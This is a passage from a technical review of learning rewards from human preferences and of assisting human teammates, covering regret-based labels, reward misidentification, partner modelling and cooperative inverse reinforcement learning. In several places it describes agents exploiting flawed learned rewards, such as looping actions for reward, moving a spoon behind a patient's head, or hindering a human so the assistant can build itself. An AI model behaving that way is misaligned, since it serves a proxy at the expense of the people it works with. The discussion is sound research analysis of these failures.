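This is the same shortfall as the regret of a policy, counted over the few actions in a clip. The two accounts of a label are

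$$P_{\text{sum}}[\sigma^1\succ\sigma^2]=\frac{1}{1+\exp\big(\sum_t r(s_t^2,a_t^2)-\sum_t r(s_t^1,a_t^1)\big)}$$

$$P_{\text{regret}}[\sigma^1\succ\sigma^2]=\frac{1}{1+\exp\big(\text{regret}(\sigma^1)-\text{regret}(\sigma^2)\big)}$$

The upper formula is the Bradley–Terry model in a different form. To see how the summed-reward and regret models differ, suppose each step has a reward of −1 and the agent starts five steps from its goal. In one clip it takes two steps towards the goal, and in the other it takes two steps away. Both clips total −2, so the summed-reward model predicts that people choose each clip 50% of the time. The steps towards the goal have no regret, but the steps away have a regret of 4 because they leave the agent seven steps from the goal when it could have been three. The regret model therefore predicts that people prefer the clip in which the agent approaches the goal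 98% of the time.

Knox and colleagues prove that if labels follow regret, unlimited labels on every pair of segments determine the set of best policies. Segments without a mistake have zero regret, the lowest possible, so they rank above all others and together show every best action. The proof holds with or without noise in the labels. Labels that follow summed reward may not determine the best policies when the labels are noise-free or when the agent can end the task early. The same is true for one-step segments if the discount factor is unknown, because it can change the best policy but doesn't affect those labels. Skalse and colleagues reach a more favourable result for summed reward partly because they take the discount factor as given.

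The regret proof needs a labeller who recognises the best actions, and Knox and colleagues tested whether people's answers resemble that model. They recruited people online and taught them a game in which a van drives across a 10 × 10 grid. Reaching the destination adds 50 to the total reward, hitting a sheep subtracts 50, and each step normally reduces it too. After excluding people who had misunderstood the game, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 people. On preferences held out from fitting, the summed-reward model had an average loss of 0.62 and the regret model 0.57, compared with 0.69 for guessing. Among pairs of clips with the same difference in total reward, people also tended to prefer the clip that left the van in a better position.

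The regret model fits better than the summed-reward model, but neither fits well. The regret model's loss of 0.57 corresponds roughly to giving the person's actual answer a probability of 0.57, and the summed-reward model's loss of 0.62 to a probability of 0.54. The regret model led to near-optimal driving more often with between about 18 and 90 labels, but both models always did with about 180 or more. The researchers had collected some of the pairs specifically to help the summed-reward model, which did worse than random driving without them. But they tested only one small map and had taught the participants the rewards beforehand.

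Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge by either standard, depending on their training and the interface. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) proposes training procedures and interfaces that steer people towards whichever preference model the algorithm assumes.

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, offer an explanation for why methods based on summed reward work so well even if people do judge by regret. Fitting summed reward to regret-based labels produces an estimate of the *advantage*, Q\*(s, a) − V\*(s), which is zero for the best action in each state and negative for the rest. An agent that treats the exact advantage as its reward has the same best policies as one that has the true reward. It may even learn faster, since each step already shows whether the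 action was a mistake. However, errors in the estimate can change which policies are best. If the estimated advantages of picking up an onion and putting it back summed to slightly more than zero, the agent could keep collecting reward by repeating the two actions forever.

In a team, the advantage also depends on the human's habits, because whether the agent has made a mistake depends on what she does next. If she counts as part of the agent's environment, the action with zero advantage is the best response to her in particular. The proof that using the advantage as the reward preserves the best policies relies only on the highest reward in every state being zero, not on how one state leads to the next. An agent trained on the exact advantage from one partner would therefore have no reason to act differently with another, whereas an agent trained on the team reward would adapt.

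### The bowl on the passing counter

The same problem can arise without any mistake about what a label means. Suppose the kitchen has a counter where the agent can leave clean bowls for the human. Reward A gives 20 for each delivered soup, and reward B gives 20 each time the agent puts a fresh bowl on the counter. In the training data, the human always takes the bowl, fills it and delivers the soup, and each clip covers complete orders. Every clip therefore has as many bowls as deliveries, so its total is the same under A and B. Both rewards predict the same probability for every label, so more labels of this kind would never distinguish them.

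Now a human who fetches her own bowls joins the team. She can deliver six soups in a shift by herself, or ten if the agent loads the pot. An agent trained on A learns to load the pot, and the team earns 200. An agent trained on B puts out ten bowls that nobody uses. Its learned reward is still 200, but the team earns 120, a regret of 80.

With the original human, B is A with potential-based shaping, where the potential is 20 for each bowl the agent has supplied and the human has not yet delivered. Full shaping would also be safe with the new human, because it would subtract 20 for each bowl left unused at the end and still give 20 for soup served in a bowl she fetched herself. B does neither, but the data contained no examples of either case.

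Shorter clips would help only if the human compares summed reward. A clip that ends with the bowl on the counter totals 0 under A and 20 under B. If she wants A and compares totals, she should be indifferent between this clip and one where the agent stands idle, and her indifference would count against B. If she wants A but judges by regret, she prefers the clip with the bowl because she is about to use it, and her answer wrongly supports B.

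Two reward functions may give the same total to every segment that can occur while the human follows one partner policy. Her labels then cannot distinguish them, whatever the agent does, even if they disagree completely about how to work with a different partner. Skalse and colleagues describe a similar problem when the environment changes. If the agent can then reach very different states, its learned reward in those states depends mostly on which of the equally good fits the learning algorithm happens to select. They suggest combining data from several environments, which for a team could mean data from several partners.

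### Features that accompany success

A network can base its reward on the wrong feature even when the labels contain evidence against it, unlike in the bowl example, where no label could separate the two rewards. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, studied this in three simulated tasks: moving a robot arm to a target, feeding a patient with a spoon, and scratching an itch on a person's arm. They trained a reward network on 52,326 scripted comparisons per task, tested it on new comparisons of the same kind, and then trained a policy on the learned reward.

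| Task | Correct on new comparisons | Success, learned reward | Success, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The networks predicted the labels well, but the policies they produced were poor. In the feeding data, the spoon nearly always approached the mouth from the front, and the network learned to reward a lower signed difference between spoon and mouth instead of a shorter distance. Under that reward, moving the spoon past the mouth and behind the patient's head earns more than feeding her. In the reaching task, fast rotation happened to correlate with slightly higher reward in the data, and the trained arm folded up and spun. In all three tasks, the learned reward was higher for the bad policy than for the good one, so the fault was in the reward, not in the policy training.

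Removing irrelevant inputs such as joint speeds greatly improved the reaching policy but did not help with feeding, where the network had misused a relevant input. Label noise also made the policies much worse, although accuracy on new comparisons stayed high.

Hiding a relevant input reduced performance even more. When the feeding network could not observe the food, it learned to bring the spoon to the mouth without keeping the food on it, and success fell from 97.3% to 4.0%. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99.0% of the time with the same information missing. A teammate's reasons are often hidden too. Suppose the human wants the agent away from the stove because she is about to turn round with hot soup. If the recorded state omits which way she faces, the network can only fit her labels using the other recorded variables.

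These experiments used a fixed set of comparisons, made by adding random actions to a good policy. PEBBLE's training loop keeps collecting new comparisons of the agent's latest behaviour, so the human would soon see a clip of the spoon behind the patient's head and could reject it. Tien and colleagues suggested this kind of repeated querying as a remedy but explored it only briefly. The results are therefore most worrying for a team that collects its labels only once.

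Part of the difficulty is that a label covers a whole segment. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, plotted the rewards that a standard network had learned for a robot closing a box. The learned rewards were almost flat within each segment, while the true reward varied considerably. Their method gives more weight to the timesteps that most resemble an expert's demonstration. With 100 labels and one demonstration, success at closing the box rose from 1.6% to 46.8%. In the bowl example, though, a demonstration with the original human would show the agent putting out bowls, so the extra weight could easily favour B.

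### Queries aimed at what is still open

If the trouble comes from two features that usually occur together, the natural remedy is to ask about cases where only one is present. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (Chen, Toyer and Shkurti, 2024) introduces six small grid tasks to test this. In three of them, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples while it moves and settles when it stops. A successful agent stops at the goal, so still water accompanies success, but a network that rewards still water rewards the agent for stopping anywhere.

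Their method keeps the recorded runs in a ranked list. At each round it picks the run whose place in the list would reveal most about the reward, and asks the human to compare it with others until its place is clear. Each placement implies a preference between that run and every other run in the list. On a task where the agent has to cross a row of lava, the method averaged a return of 17.65, compared with 8.70 for standard preference learning, mostly because fewer of the five training runs settled on the wrong feature. Chen and colleagues call the statistical evidence not particularly strong. They also kept the noise in the labels low, and an incorrect answer could do more harm than usual with this method because it misplaces a run relative to many others.

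The method can only choose among recorded runs. In the tasks where a goal's usual position or colour misleads the network, about one training example in ten breaks the pattern, and a good selection rule can find those examples. If the human always takes the bowl, no example breaks the pattern, so no selection rule would help.

Merker and colleagues can construct more informative pairs. Before asking questions, their robot discards what it learned about poorly taught features and treats all values of those features as equally likely, so the most informative queries are those that differ on them. A language model also reads the task description and flags features that probably don't matter, and the robot assumes those have little weight. The largest gain, 30.8% over standard querying, came after four queries in a task where the robot had learned poorly both how far to stay from a person and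 whether it could point a kitchen utensil at her. When the robot wrongly classed a well-taught feature as poorly taught, it discarded good information and initially performed worse.

This robot controls how close the mug comes to the laptop, so it can generate two clips that differ mainly in that distance. The agent in the kitchen cannot make the human fetch her own bowl, so someone would have to ask her to work differently for a while, or simulate a partner who does and show her the result. Participants in the robot study already judged simulated clips, because running arbitrary motions on a real arm would have been unsafe. A designer could do the same for a team, but would first have to suspect that the agent might be learning a reward that depends on bowls.

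## Learning while the human acts in the same task

When the human also acts in the task, every clip she judges includes the human's role, so the program needs actions for that role before it can build a query. It can record her actions while she works or generate them with a simulated human.

*Benchmarking Multi-Agent Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning for Human-AI Teaming* (Bhambri, Murthy and colleagues, 2023), another version of the study described earlier, gives the example of a robot with two arms. The human steers the arm that holds a peg, and the agent steers the arm that holds a plate with a hole in it. She has already chosen where to bring the peg, and she wants the agent to keep the plate level and approach slowly. She can't easily demonstrate the agent's part while steering her own arm, but she can compare clips. However, in an invented clip the peg may travel somewhere she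 would never take it, so a plate position that is right in the clip may be wrong for where she plans to bring the peg.

The human is supposed to favour clips that match her plan and also bring a higher return, but these criteria can conflict. Suppose that in one clip she leaves the stove, which she never does, and the team still delivers a soup for 20 points. In the other clip she works as usual and the agent adds an onion, but the team delivers nothing and earns no points. Only the second clip matches how her team plays. If she picks it, the network may learn to reward her for staying at the stove, because it takes both players' actions as input. The agent doesn't control her actions, but it might learn to bring about situations in which she stays there.

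### Plans and access

*Human flexibility* is the number of policies the human is willing to follow. Counting these policies is simpler than using the formula that Bhambri and colleagues also give, which yields a flexibility of 2 for a human with a single policy, while in their text they put it at 0 in one place and 1 in another.

*Access to the partner policy* is the share of training in which the agent can obtain the human's real actions. With 50% access, the human acts during the first half of training, and the program generates her actions during the second half.

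*Specified Orchestration* is the case with one policy and full access. The human follows a single plan throughout training, so the agent can treat her as part of the environment, and the problem becomes ordinary single-agent preference learning. Bhambri and colleagues treat these results as a loose upper bound for their algorithms. The bound applies to teams in which the human keeps that plan. If the plan is mediocre, a team whose human is open to a better one could exceed the bound.

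Full access takes far more of her time than labelling does. The training runs on one of the walking tasks last about a million timesteps, so at ten timesteps a second she would have to act for nearly 28 hours. Answering the 1,400 queries would take her less than two hours at the pace of the contractors in Christiano and colleagues' experiments.

### Half a body each

Bhambri and colleagues tested three algorithms, PEBBLE, SURF and RUNE, on eight tasks. Three are Highway tasks, including the overtaking task described earlier. The other two start both cars in the right or the middle lane and have the agent pass on the left. The remaining five tasks come from MuJoCo, a physics simulator, and split one simulated body between the players. In Walker, the human moves the right leg and the agent the left, and in Cheetah, she moves the front joints and the agent the back ones, so neither player can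 make the body run properly alone.

A script supplied the labels, and the researchers also simulated the human's actions. They trained a single controller for both players on the task's reward, then used its actions for the human's joints or car. The simulated human's actions were therefore trained to work with those of the controller's other half. The limit was 800 labels on Highway and 1,400 on the split bodies.

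Bhambri and colleagues report that all three algorithms reached optimal returns under Specified Orchestration. They also report that RUNE consistently did better than the other two on the split bodies, so the returns can't all have been strictly optimal. Each learning curve averages three runs, which is few for ranking algorithms but probably enough to show the large drops in the other conditions.

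They measured those drops on the Highway tasks and on Cheetah. With partial access, the agent had the human's actions for only the first 50% of training on Highway and the first 10% on Cheetah. Returns fell sharply as soon as that access ended. With no access, returns on every task were far below those under Specified Orchestration.

In a separate test, the agent had full access but the human drew one of three policies at random for each episode. Returns also fell in this test, most on Cheetah. Bhambri and colleagues call it counterintuitive that a more flexible human makes the agent worse, and explain the drop by their requirement that the agent work with all three policies.

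The word "flexibility" may be causing some of the surprise, because a flexible colleague is usually one who adjusts to you. If the human adjusted to the agent, the agent would need to fit only one of her three plans, and extra plans could only make that easier. In the experiment, she picks a plan without regard to the agent and keeps to it for the whole episode, so her flexibility makes her unpredictable to the agent.

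The agent also could not use memory to work out the human's plan, because the formal set-up lets policies depend only on the current state. Suppose a cook fills the left pot on some shifts and the right pot on others. An agent that remembered the last minute could tell which kind of shift it was in. Without memory, it has to choose the same action on both kinds of shift whenever the kitchen looks the same.

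### A partner who moves at random

Once the agent's access runs out, the program fills in the human's part with random actions. With 10% access on Cheetah, the front of the body moves at random for about 900,000 of the million timesteps. This changes both what the clips show and the partner the agent practises with. Practising with a random partner could cause poor results even if the agent had learned the reward perfectly.

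In a hypothetical kitchen, only the agent can reach the onions. Working alone, it delivers four soups in a shift. If it passes the onions to a competent human, the team delivers ten. If it passes them to a partner who moves at random, the team delivers almost none, since the partner has only a one in 7,776 chance of performing even a particular sequence of five actions. An agent trained with the random partner would learn to work alone. Even with an exactly correct reward function, it would then earn 80 with the competent human when 200 was possible, a regret of 120.

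The earlier bound on regret, which covered only errors in the reward, can include errors about the human as well. Let δ be the largest difference, in any state, between the imagined and the real human's action probabilities, measured so that δ = 0.001 means the two need differ in only one action out of a thousand. Let Δ be the range of the team reward in one timestep. A wrong action by the human changes the return by at most Δ/(1 − γ), and this can happen at every timestep, so

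$$\text{regret} \le \frac{2\varepsilon}{1-\gamma} + \frac{2\delta\Delta}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

With γ = 0.99 and Δ = 20, an imagined human who is wrong once in a thousand actions adds 400 points to the bound, while the reward error in the earlier example adds 20. This is a worst case, and most wrong moves in a kitchen waste only a second or two. But the second term contains a square because a wrong action also changes the states that follow. For a random partner, the bound is larger than anything the team could earn, so it guarantees nothing even when the learned reward is perfect.

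Bhambri and colleagues conclude that restricted access severely impairs reward learning, but their experiments can't separate its effect from that of practising with a bad partner. The speed of the drop suggests that the partner matters a great deal, because a running body stumbles as soon as half of it moves at random, while a trained network takes longer to forget a reward or a policy. If the plotted returns come from episodes with the random partner, some of the drop would occur whatever the agent had learned. Training an agent on the true reward with the same random partner would show how much of the drop is due to the partner.

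The labels are also easier to learn from than a person's would be. By definition, the human takes into account whether a clip shows her behaviour correctly, but the script only adds up the task reward, so it would favour a clip in which the front leg flails and the cheetah happens to lurch forward. When two totals are equal, the script picks at random. This hardly matters in these tasks, where the reward varies at almost every timestep, but most short clips in the soup kitchen contain no delivery, so most of the labels there would be random.

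### Twenty people and a helper

Bhambri and colleagues also ran a study in which 20 people played alongside a computer-controlled helper in a cooking game modelled on Overcooked. In one version, participants had to watch the helper and adapt to it. In the other, which represented Specified Orchestration, the helper followed a fixed plan, and the game gave participants a plan to go with it, highlighting the suggested action in red.

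People finished sooner with the plan, but the paper reports three different pairs of times. The main text gives 93 seconds for adapting and 46 for following the plan, the appendix text gives 121 and 76, and a table in the appendix gives 112 and 81. The plan saved between 28% and 51% of the time, depending on which pair is right. The appendix reports the difference in total time as statistically significant (p = 0.043).

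The participant counts are also a problem, because they cover only 16 of the 20 people. Six reportedly adapted to the helper, two of them successfully, and the ten who reportedly did not adapt all succeeded.

Participants also compared the versions on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant no difference and lower numbers meant "more when adapting". Mental demand averaged 3.1, so adapting seemed somewhat harder. Task efficiency averaged 3.95, which is practically no difference, although Bhambri and colleagues say people felt more efficient with the plan.

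The helper in this study did not learn from human preferences, and nobody labelled clips. The roles were also roughly the reverse of those in the definition, in which the human decides on a plan and the agent learns to fit it. People unsurprisingly play faster when the game shows them the next move. But the study suggests that improvising around a partner is tiring, which is a reason to want an agent that adapts to the human.

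### Better partners to train with

Copying the human is the obvious improvement on random actions. Carroll and colleagues recorded about 16 games between pairs of people for each kitchen layout, 18,000 timesteps in total. They used behaviour cloning, which trains a network to predict a player's next action from the state. The agent then practised with this clone in place of the human. For testing, they built a second clone from games they had held back.

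Agents that had practised with the first clone did much better with the second than agents that had practised with copies of themselves. The advantage was smaller with real people but still present in most layouts. The clones were crude and sometimes kept walking into the same obstacle, so the researchers made stuck clones take a random action. A separate agent that used the clone's predictions to plan ahead could do far worse than one that knew the test partner exactly. A partner model can evidently be quite wrong and still be useful for practice, but planning on its exact predictions is riskier.

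Cloning might suit preference-based learning because it needs recordings but no rewards. Bhambri and colleagues suggest it as future work. But the human behaves differently beside a useless agent than beside a good one. A clone made early in training would fetch every onion itself, so an agent that practised with it would have little reason to start fetching them. The recordings would have to continue as the agent improved. Cloning also uses the human's actions only to predict what she does next, whereas methods such as Interactive IRL use them as evidence about the goal.

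Another approach trains the agent with many simulated partners, in the hope that a real person will resemble some of them. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (Yang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) generates these partners with a network. One part of the network compresses a recorded run into a few numbers that describe the partner's style. Another part predicts the partner's next action from those numbers and the partner's history, so drawing new numbers produces a new partner.

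The agents see only a small window around themselves, so a partner is often out of sight. Another network uses what the agent has seen to estimate where the partner is, what she will do in the next few steps, and what she tends to do over a longer period. During training, recordings of the simulated partners provide the correct answers. After training, the agent relies on its own observations.

Yang and colleagues tested this on a burrito-making game with 12 simulated partners new to the agent. On an open layout, their method scored 249.0 on average, against 165.5 for the best of six earlier methods. With the generated partners alone, it scored 181.6, so most of the gain came from adding the predictions. On a layout that forces the players to cooperate, it scored 25.4 and the best earlier method scored 24.0, a difference well within the error. A method called E3T, whose partners mix the agent's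 own policy with random actions, scored lowest on the open layout, at 55.3.

They also had 66 people play with three of the agents without knowing which was which. Participants scored the most points with the new agent and ranked it first most often. Varied partners could also help with reward learning. In the bowl example, some of them would have fetched their own bowls, which could have helped if the human had labeled those clips.

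All of these agents trained on a reward supplied by the environment. The Minecraft assistant of Laidlaw and colleagues did too, although it faced about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. Earlier assistance games had around ten or fewer reward parameters.

The parts that predict the partner don't need this reward. A designer could learn the partner's behaviour from recordings and the reward from labels, then train the agent on both. Generating varied partners would be harder, because simulated cooks usually become competent by training on the score. If they trained on the learned reward instead, its errors would affect the partners as well as the agent. For example, a network that wrongly rewarded bowls on the counter might produce a population of partners who put them there.

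The game's score may also be a poor measure of what the human wants from the team. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (2025) describes experiments with a cooperative card game in which an agent's task performance perhaps only weakly predicted whether people liked it as a teammate. In *Human-AI Collaboration* (2025), people preferred partners that considered their intentions and left them something meaningful to do. A designer can't count on score and preference going together as they did in the burrito game. For example, if a cook wants to make part of the soup herself, deliveries alone don't measure the team's reward.

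### Real people and no environment reward

The setup in *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), by DeepMind's Interactive Agents Team, is much closer to a real team. The agent shares a simulated playhouse with a person, who spends five minutes asking it questions or giving it instructions, such as to put a tissue roll in the bathtub. The environment supplies no reward for training.

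The team first trained the agent to imitate people who had followed such instructions from other people. They then recorded people working with the agent. Raters watched these and other recordings and marked moments when the player made progress or made a mistake. They made 5.1 million marks on 364,690 episodes, or about 30,000 hours of play.

The raters did not compare separate clips. Two episodes may involve different rooms and different requests, which makes it hard to say which went better. The method compares moments within one episode instead. A network assigns a utility U to everything that has happened up to a given time. If a rater marked progress between time t and a later time t′, the method counts the later moment as preferred, with probability

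$$P[\,t' \succ t\,]=\frac{1}{1+\exp\big(U(x_{\le t})-U(x_{\le t'})\big)}$$

where $x_{\le t}$ is the record up to time t. This is the Bradley–Terry formula with utilities in place of summed rewards. The agent's reward at each step is the change in utility:

$$r_t = U(x_{\le t+1})-U(x_{\le t})$$

Over an episode, these rewards add up to the final utility minus the starting utility. An agent that repeatedly picks up and drops a cup gains nothing, as long as each drop lowers the utility by as much as the pick-up raised it.

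Training used recordings of human players instead of live ones. The program recreates the room as it was, and the recorded person repeats her words and movements while the agent acts freely. Her behaviour is real, but she can't respond to the agent, so if it asks which tissue roll she means, she carries on as she did before. This works tolerably when one player mostly gives an instruction and waits. It would work less well in a kitchen, where the recorded cook would reach for an onion on the counter whether or not the agent had put one there.

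The finished agent then worked with live human partners, who judged 89% of the interactions successful, significantly more than for the agent trained only by imitation. The researchers report this as 93% of the human success rate in one part of the paper and 92% in another. They also trained agents on scripted true rewards for six simple test tasks. Those agents did well on the tasks but poorly on requests that people had made up, so the learned reward was more useful for these broader requests than correct rewards for the six tasks.

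In a smaller experiment on building towers, the researchers repeated the cycle. They recorded 55,000 episodes with the imitation agent, trained a better agent from raters' marks, recorded 66,000 more episodes with that agent, and trained again. The agent from the second round of training scored higher than people did on the same test. New recordings of this kind would also keep a partner model up to date, though few teams could collect so many.

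The experiment shows that an agent can learn to help real people from human judgements alone. It leaves out part of the problem, because the raters were not the partners. They judged progress towards a goal the partner had stated aloud, so they couldn't know about wishes she kept to herself. The partner's work also depended little on the agent's timing, unlike that of two people sharing a stove.

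### Labels from someone who is busy

A partner who supplies the labels herself has to do so while doing her own job. *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues, 2026) covers 20 studies in which robots learned from the feedback of real participants. Seven of them collected preferences, and ten were pilots with fewer than 25 people. Several trained the robot in simulation or on synthetic feedback before using any feedback from people, and the review cites only two that measured how well the person did her own task.

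They also ran their own experiment, in which 44 people in virtual reality sorted crates while a robot fetched and carried for them. Participants gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on whether the robot kept enough distance. For one group, the question appeared after every third crate the robot took to the conveyor belt. The other group could open it whenever they liked.

The prompted group gave about nine answers each, 93% of them positive, while the group that volunteered answers gave about five each, 78% of them positive. But the volunteered answers were a much better match for how safe people later said they had felt. Mental workload did not clearly differ between the groups. Coroiu and colleagues suggest that prompting people just as the robot completes a delivery may encourage a thumbs-up, even if the robot came too close a minute earlier.

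The robot did not learn from this feedback, so we don't know which group would have trained it better. The researchers also excluded four people who gave no feedback, and a robot that relies on volunteered feedback may well encounter more people like them. The result still poses a problem for PEBBLE and similar methods, in which the program decides when to ask and which clips to show. A cook may have the most to say just after the agent has bumped into her, when the program has no query ready. If the program saves that moment and asks at the end of the shift, she can compare the clips without interruption, but she may remember the collision differently by then.

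## Inferring the goal from the human's actions instead of asking

A cook with no time to compare clips still gives evidence of what she wants through her actions. If she walks past a full crate of onions to fetch tomatoes, she probably doesn't want onion soup. *Inverse reinforcement learning* is the standard way to use such evidence. It looks for a reward function under which someone's recorded behaviour would make sense.

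Hadfield-Menell and colleagues see two problems with using inverse reinforcement learning directly in a helper. First, an agent that watched someone make coffee every morning and adopted her reward would want coffee itself. It should instead try to maximise her reward, using her behaviour as evidence of what that reward is. The second, harder problem is that the method assumes she does the task as efficiently as she would alone. Someone training a teammate may deliberately work less efficiently, for example by stopping to show where the spare coffee is.

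### Why the human might teach

Because the two players share a payoff, a move that slightly lowers the immediate payoff can be worthwhile if it helps the agent choose better. In the earlier example, each paperclip is worth θ and each staple 1 − θ. Now the human goes first and makes two items of her choice. The robot sees them and then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. At the start, the robot treats every value of θ between 0 and 1 as equally likely.

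Suppose θ is 0.49. If the human makes two staples, they are worth 1.02, while one of each is worth only 1. But if she makes two staples, the robot infers that she prefers staples and makes 90, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. Making one of each therefore lowers the value of her own output by 0.02 but raises the value of the robot's by 4.1. Their combined output is worth 51 if she makes one of each and 92(1 − θ) if she makes two staples, so one of each is better once θ exceeds 41/92, or about 0.45. By symmetry, it stays better up to about 0.55. A human who ignored the robot would make one of each only if θ were exactly 0.5.

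Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this example to prove that when a robot expects a human to act like an expert working alone, doing so is not always her best response. They also simulated a robot learning to navigate a grid, with 500 randomly drawn rewards. The robot had significantly lower regret when the human chose an informative route than when she went straight to the most valuable spot, which taught it little beyond that spot's location. The robot did best when it expected her to make some mistakes. If it expects random behaviour, it learns nothing from her moves, and if it expects perfection, it can't tell apart the many rewards that share a best route.

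### Reducing two players to one belief

The best pair of policies seems very hard to compute, because each player's best move depends on what the other will make of it. For cooperative games with private information in general, the known algorithms take time that grows doubly exponentially. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simplify the problem with an imaginary coordinator who knows only what both players know. At each timestep, the coordinator chooses an action for the robot and a rule for the human, which assigns an action to every possible θ. She applies the rule to the θ that only she knows. Her action then changes the probability of each θ by Bayes' rule:

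$$b'(\theta) \propto b(\theta)\, \pi^H(a^H \mid s, b; \theta)$$

Here $b$ is the robot's belief before the human acts and $b'$ is its belief afterwards. The coordinator's problem is a *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP), in which a single decision-maker acts on a belief about something hidden. Each hidden state combines a world state with a θ, so there are $|\mathcal{S}| \cdot |\Theta|$ of them. Some optimal pair of policies therefore depends only on the current state, the robot's belief and, for the human, θ.

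The reduced problem can still be enormous. With six actions and ten possible goals, the coordinator must choose among 6¹⁰ rules for the human, about 60 million, at every timestep. The solution also requires the two players to agree on their policies in advance, but as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge, nobody can program the human to follow hers.

A more practical approach is to fix a model of the human and find the agent's best response to it. Laidlaw and colleagues credit Shah and colleagues' *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020) with showing that this problem is also a single-agent POMDP. The agent then needs no separate stage for learning about the goal. It watches or asks whenever it expects the information to gain the team more reward than gathering it loses. But the policy is a best response only to the modelled human, and the real human may behave differently.

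### Choosing situations that reveal the goal

An agent that acts in the task can also influence what it gets to see. Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis (2022), in *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games*, study an agent that never observes the shared reward. At the start of each episode it commits to a policy. The human sees this policy and responds with her own, which the agent then observes. Because the agent's policy is fixed for the episode, it determines what the human's actions do:

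$$P_{\pi^R}(s' \mid s, a^H) = \sum_{a^R} \pi^R(a^R \mid s)\, T(s' \mid s, a^H, a^R)$$

When the agent chooses a policy, it also chooses the environment in which the human acts. For example, if the agent's job is to unlock doors in a maze, each policy gives her a different layout, and her route through each layout rules out different goals.

A reward is *feasible* if her response would be optimal under it. Many rewards are usually feasible, including any constant reward, under which every response is optimal. The paper's Theorem 2 states that under two assumptions, the agent has a policy to which her optimal response leaves only these rewards feasible:

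$$r = \lambda_1 r^* + \lambda_2, \qquad \lambda_1 \ge 0$$

Here $r^*$ is the true reward, so apart from the constant case, only its scale and an added constant remain unknown. This assumes that the human responds optimally and that the agent can give her actions any transition probabilities. The set-up also assumes that the reward depends only on the state, that both players know how the environment works, and that the agent sees her entire policy, including what she would do in states she never reached.

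Kleine Büning and colleagues call the assumption about transitions very strong. A cook can block a doorway or withhold the onions, but can't make a step to the left produce soup. The proof also builds the revealing policy from the true reward, so an agent that doesn't know the reward can't derive the policy. It can only guess a reward and check the guess in one episode. In the proof's environment, the human is exactly indifferent between two actions in every state but one. If she breaks one of those ties differently, her response may leave other rewards feasible.

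Their algorithm drops the assumption about transitions. After each episode, the human's response gives a set of linear inequalities that any feasible reward must satisfy. A linear program with a randomly drawn objective picks a reward that satisfies all the inequalities so far. The agent computes the best joint policy for that reward, commits to its own half, and observes her new response. The algorithm's average regret falls to zero if she chooses at random among equally good responses and if, whenever a candidate reward produces a bad joint policy, at least one of her optimal responses would be suboptimal under that candidate.

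The reward for putting bowls on the counter, from the earlier example, can fail this condition. If nothing the human does affects how many bowls the agent puts out, all her responses are optimal under that reward. Watching her would never rule out that reward, and the agent could keep returning to it.

An imperfect human creates a further difficulty. A common model makes her *Boltzmann-rational*, which means that her probability of choosing an action rises exponentially with its value:

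$$\pi^H(a^H \mid s) \propto \exp\big(\beta\, Q^*(s, a^H)\big)$$

The human acts at random when β = 0 and approaches perfect play as β grows. If she always responds optimally, the agent's best commitment from every state is its part of the best joint policy. But if she makes mistakes, there may be no *dominating* policy, meaning one that is best from every state.

In a kitchen version of the paper's counterexample, a cook at the stove can serve a dish worth 3 points or walk to the pantry, where the agent can give her a biscuit worth 1 point or nothing. With β = 1, she walks to the pantry 12% of the time if the agent will give her the biscuit and 5% of the time if it won't. Starting from the stove, the team's expected score is therefore 2.76 points if the agent offers biscuits and 2.86 if it refuses. Once she is in the pantry, though, giving her the biscuit is better. Standard planning methods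 work out the best action one state at a time, so they can miss the best policy here. Kleine Büning and colleagues offer an approximate method that tracks both what will probably happen and what the human expects to happen. It outperformed the agent's half of the best joint policy, by the widest margin when the human made many mistakes.

The experiments used a game called Maze-Maker and randomly generated environments with 200 states. In Maze-Maker, the human moves a cart around a 7 × 7 grid to collect three rewards worth 1, 2 and 3, and only she knows where they are. The agent unlocks two of the four doors around the cart at each timestep. When the human acted optimally, the agent's regret fell within a few episodes to well below that of a standard method that used only her response to the first policy. When the human was noisy and only samples of her behaviour were available, the standard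 method improved as it received more data from the first environment, but data from new environments helped considerably more.

These results are averages of five and ten runs with simulated humans. The noisy human followed the same formula that the algorithm assumed, although the algorithm had to estimate β. The experiments are good evidence that varied situations are useful, but they don't show how well the method works with real people.

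### Helping to build a house without seeing the plan

Laidlaw and colleagues' Minecraft assistant is a much larger test. The players work in an 11 × 10 × 10 grid with ten block types and over 20,000 possible actions, most of which are invalid at any given moment. Placing or breaking a block correctly earns 1 point, and doing so incorrectly loses 1. There are 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, too many to list, so a network predicts the block type at each location instead.

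The researchers first tried PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. The assistant starts out not knowing what the house looks like, so most of its early blocks are wrong and lose points, and it learns to build almost nothing. The best variant contributed 7% of the house, but it replaced the shared reward with one for the assistant's own blocks only. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that such an assistant might gain by preventing the human from building, so that it can place the blocks itself.

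The paper's own algorithm, AssistanceZero, separates prediction from action. A network with memory predicts the goal and the human's next move, suggests actions, and estimates how well the rest of the game will go. A tree search then tries out sequences of moves. For each action it considers, it samples a human move from the predictions and averages the reward over the possible goals. With a simulated human, the assistant built 27% of the house and reduced the number of blocks the human had to place or break from 200 to 158.

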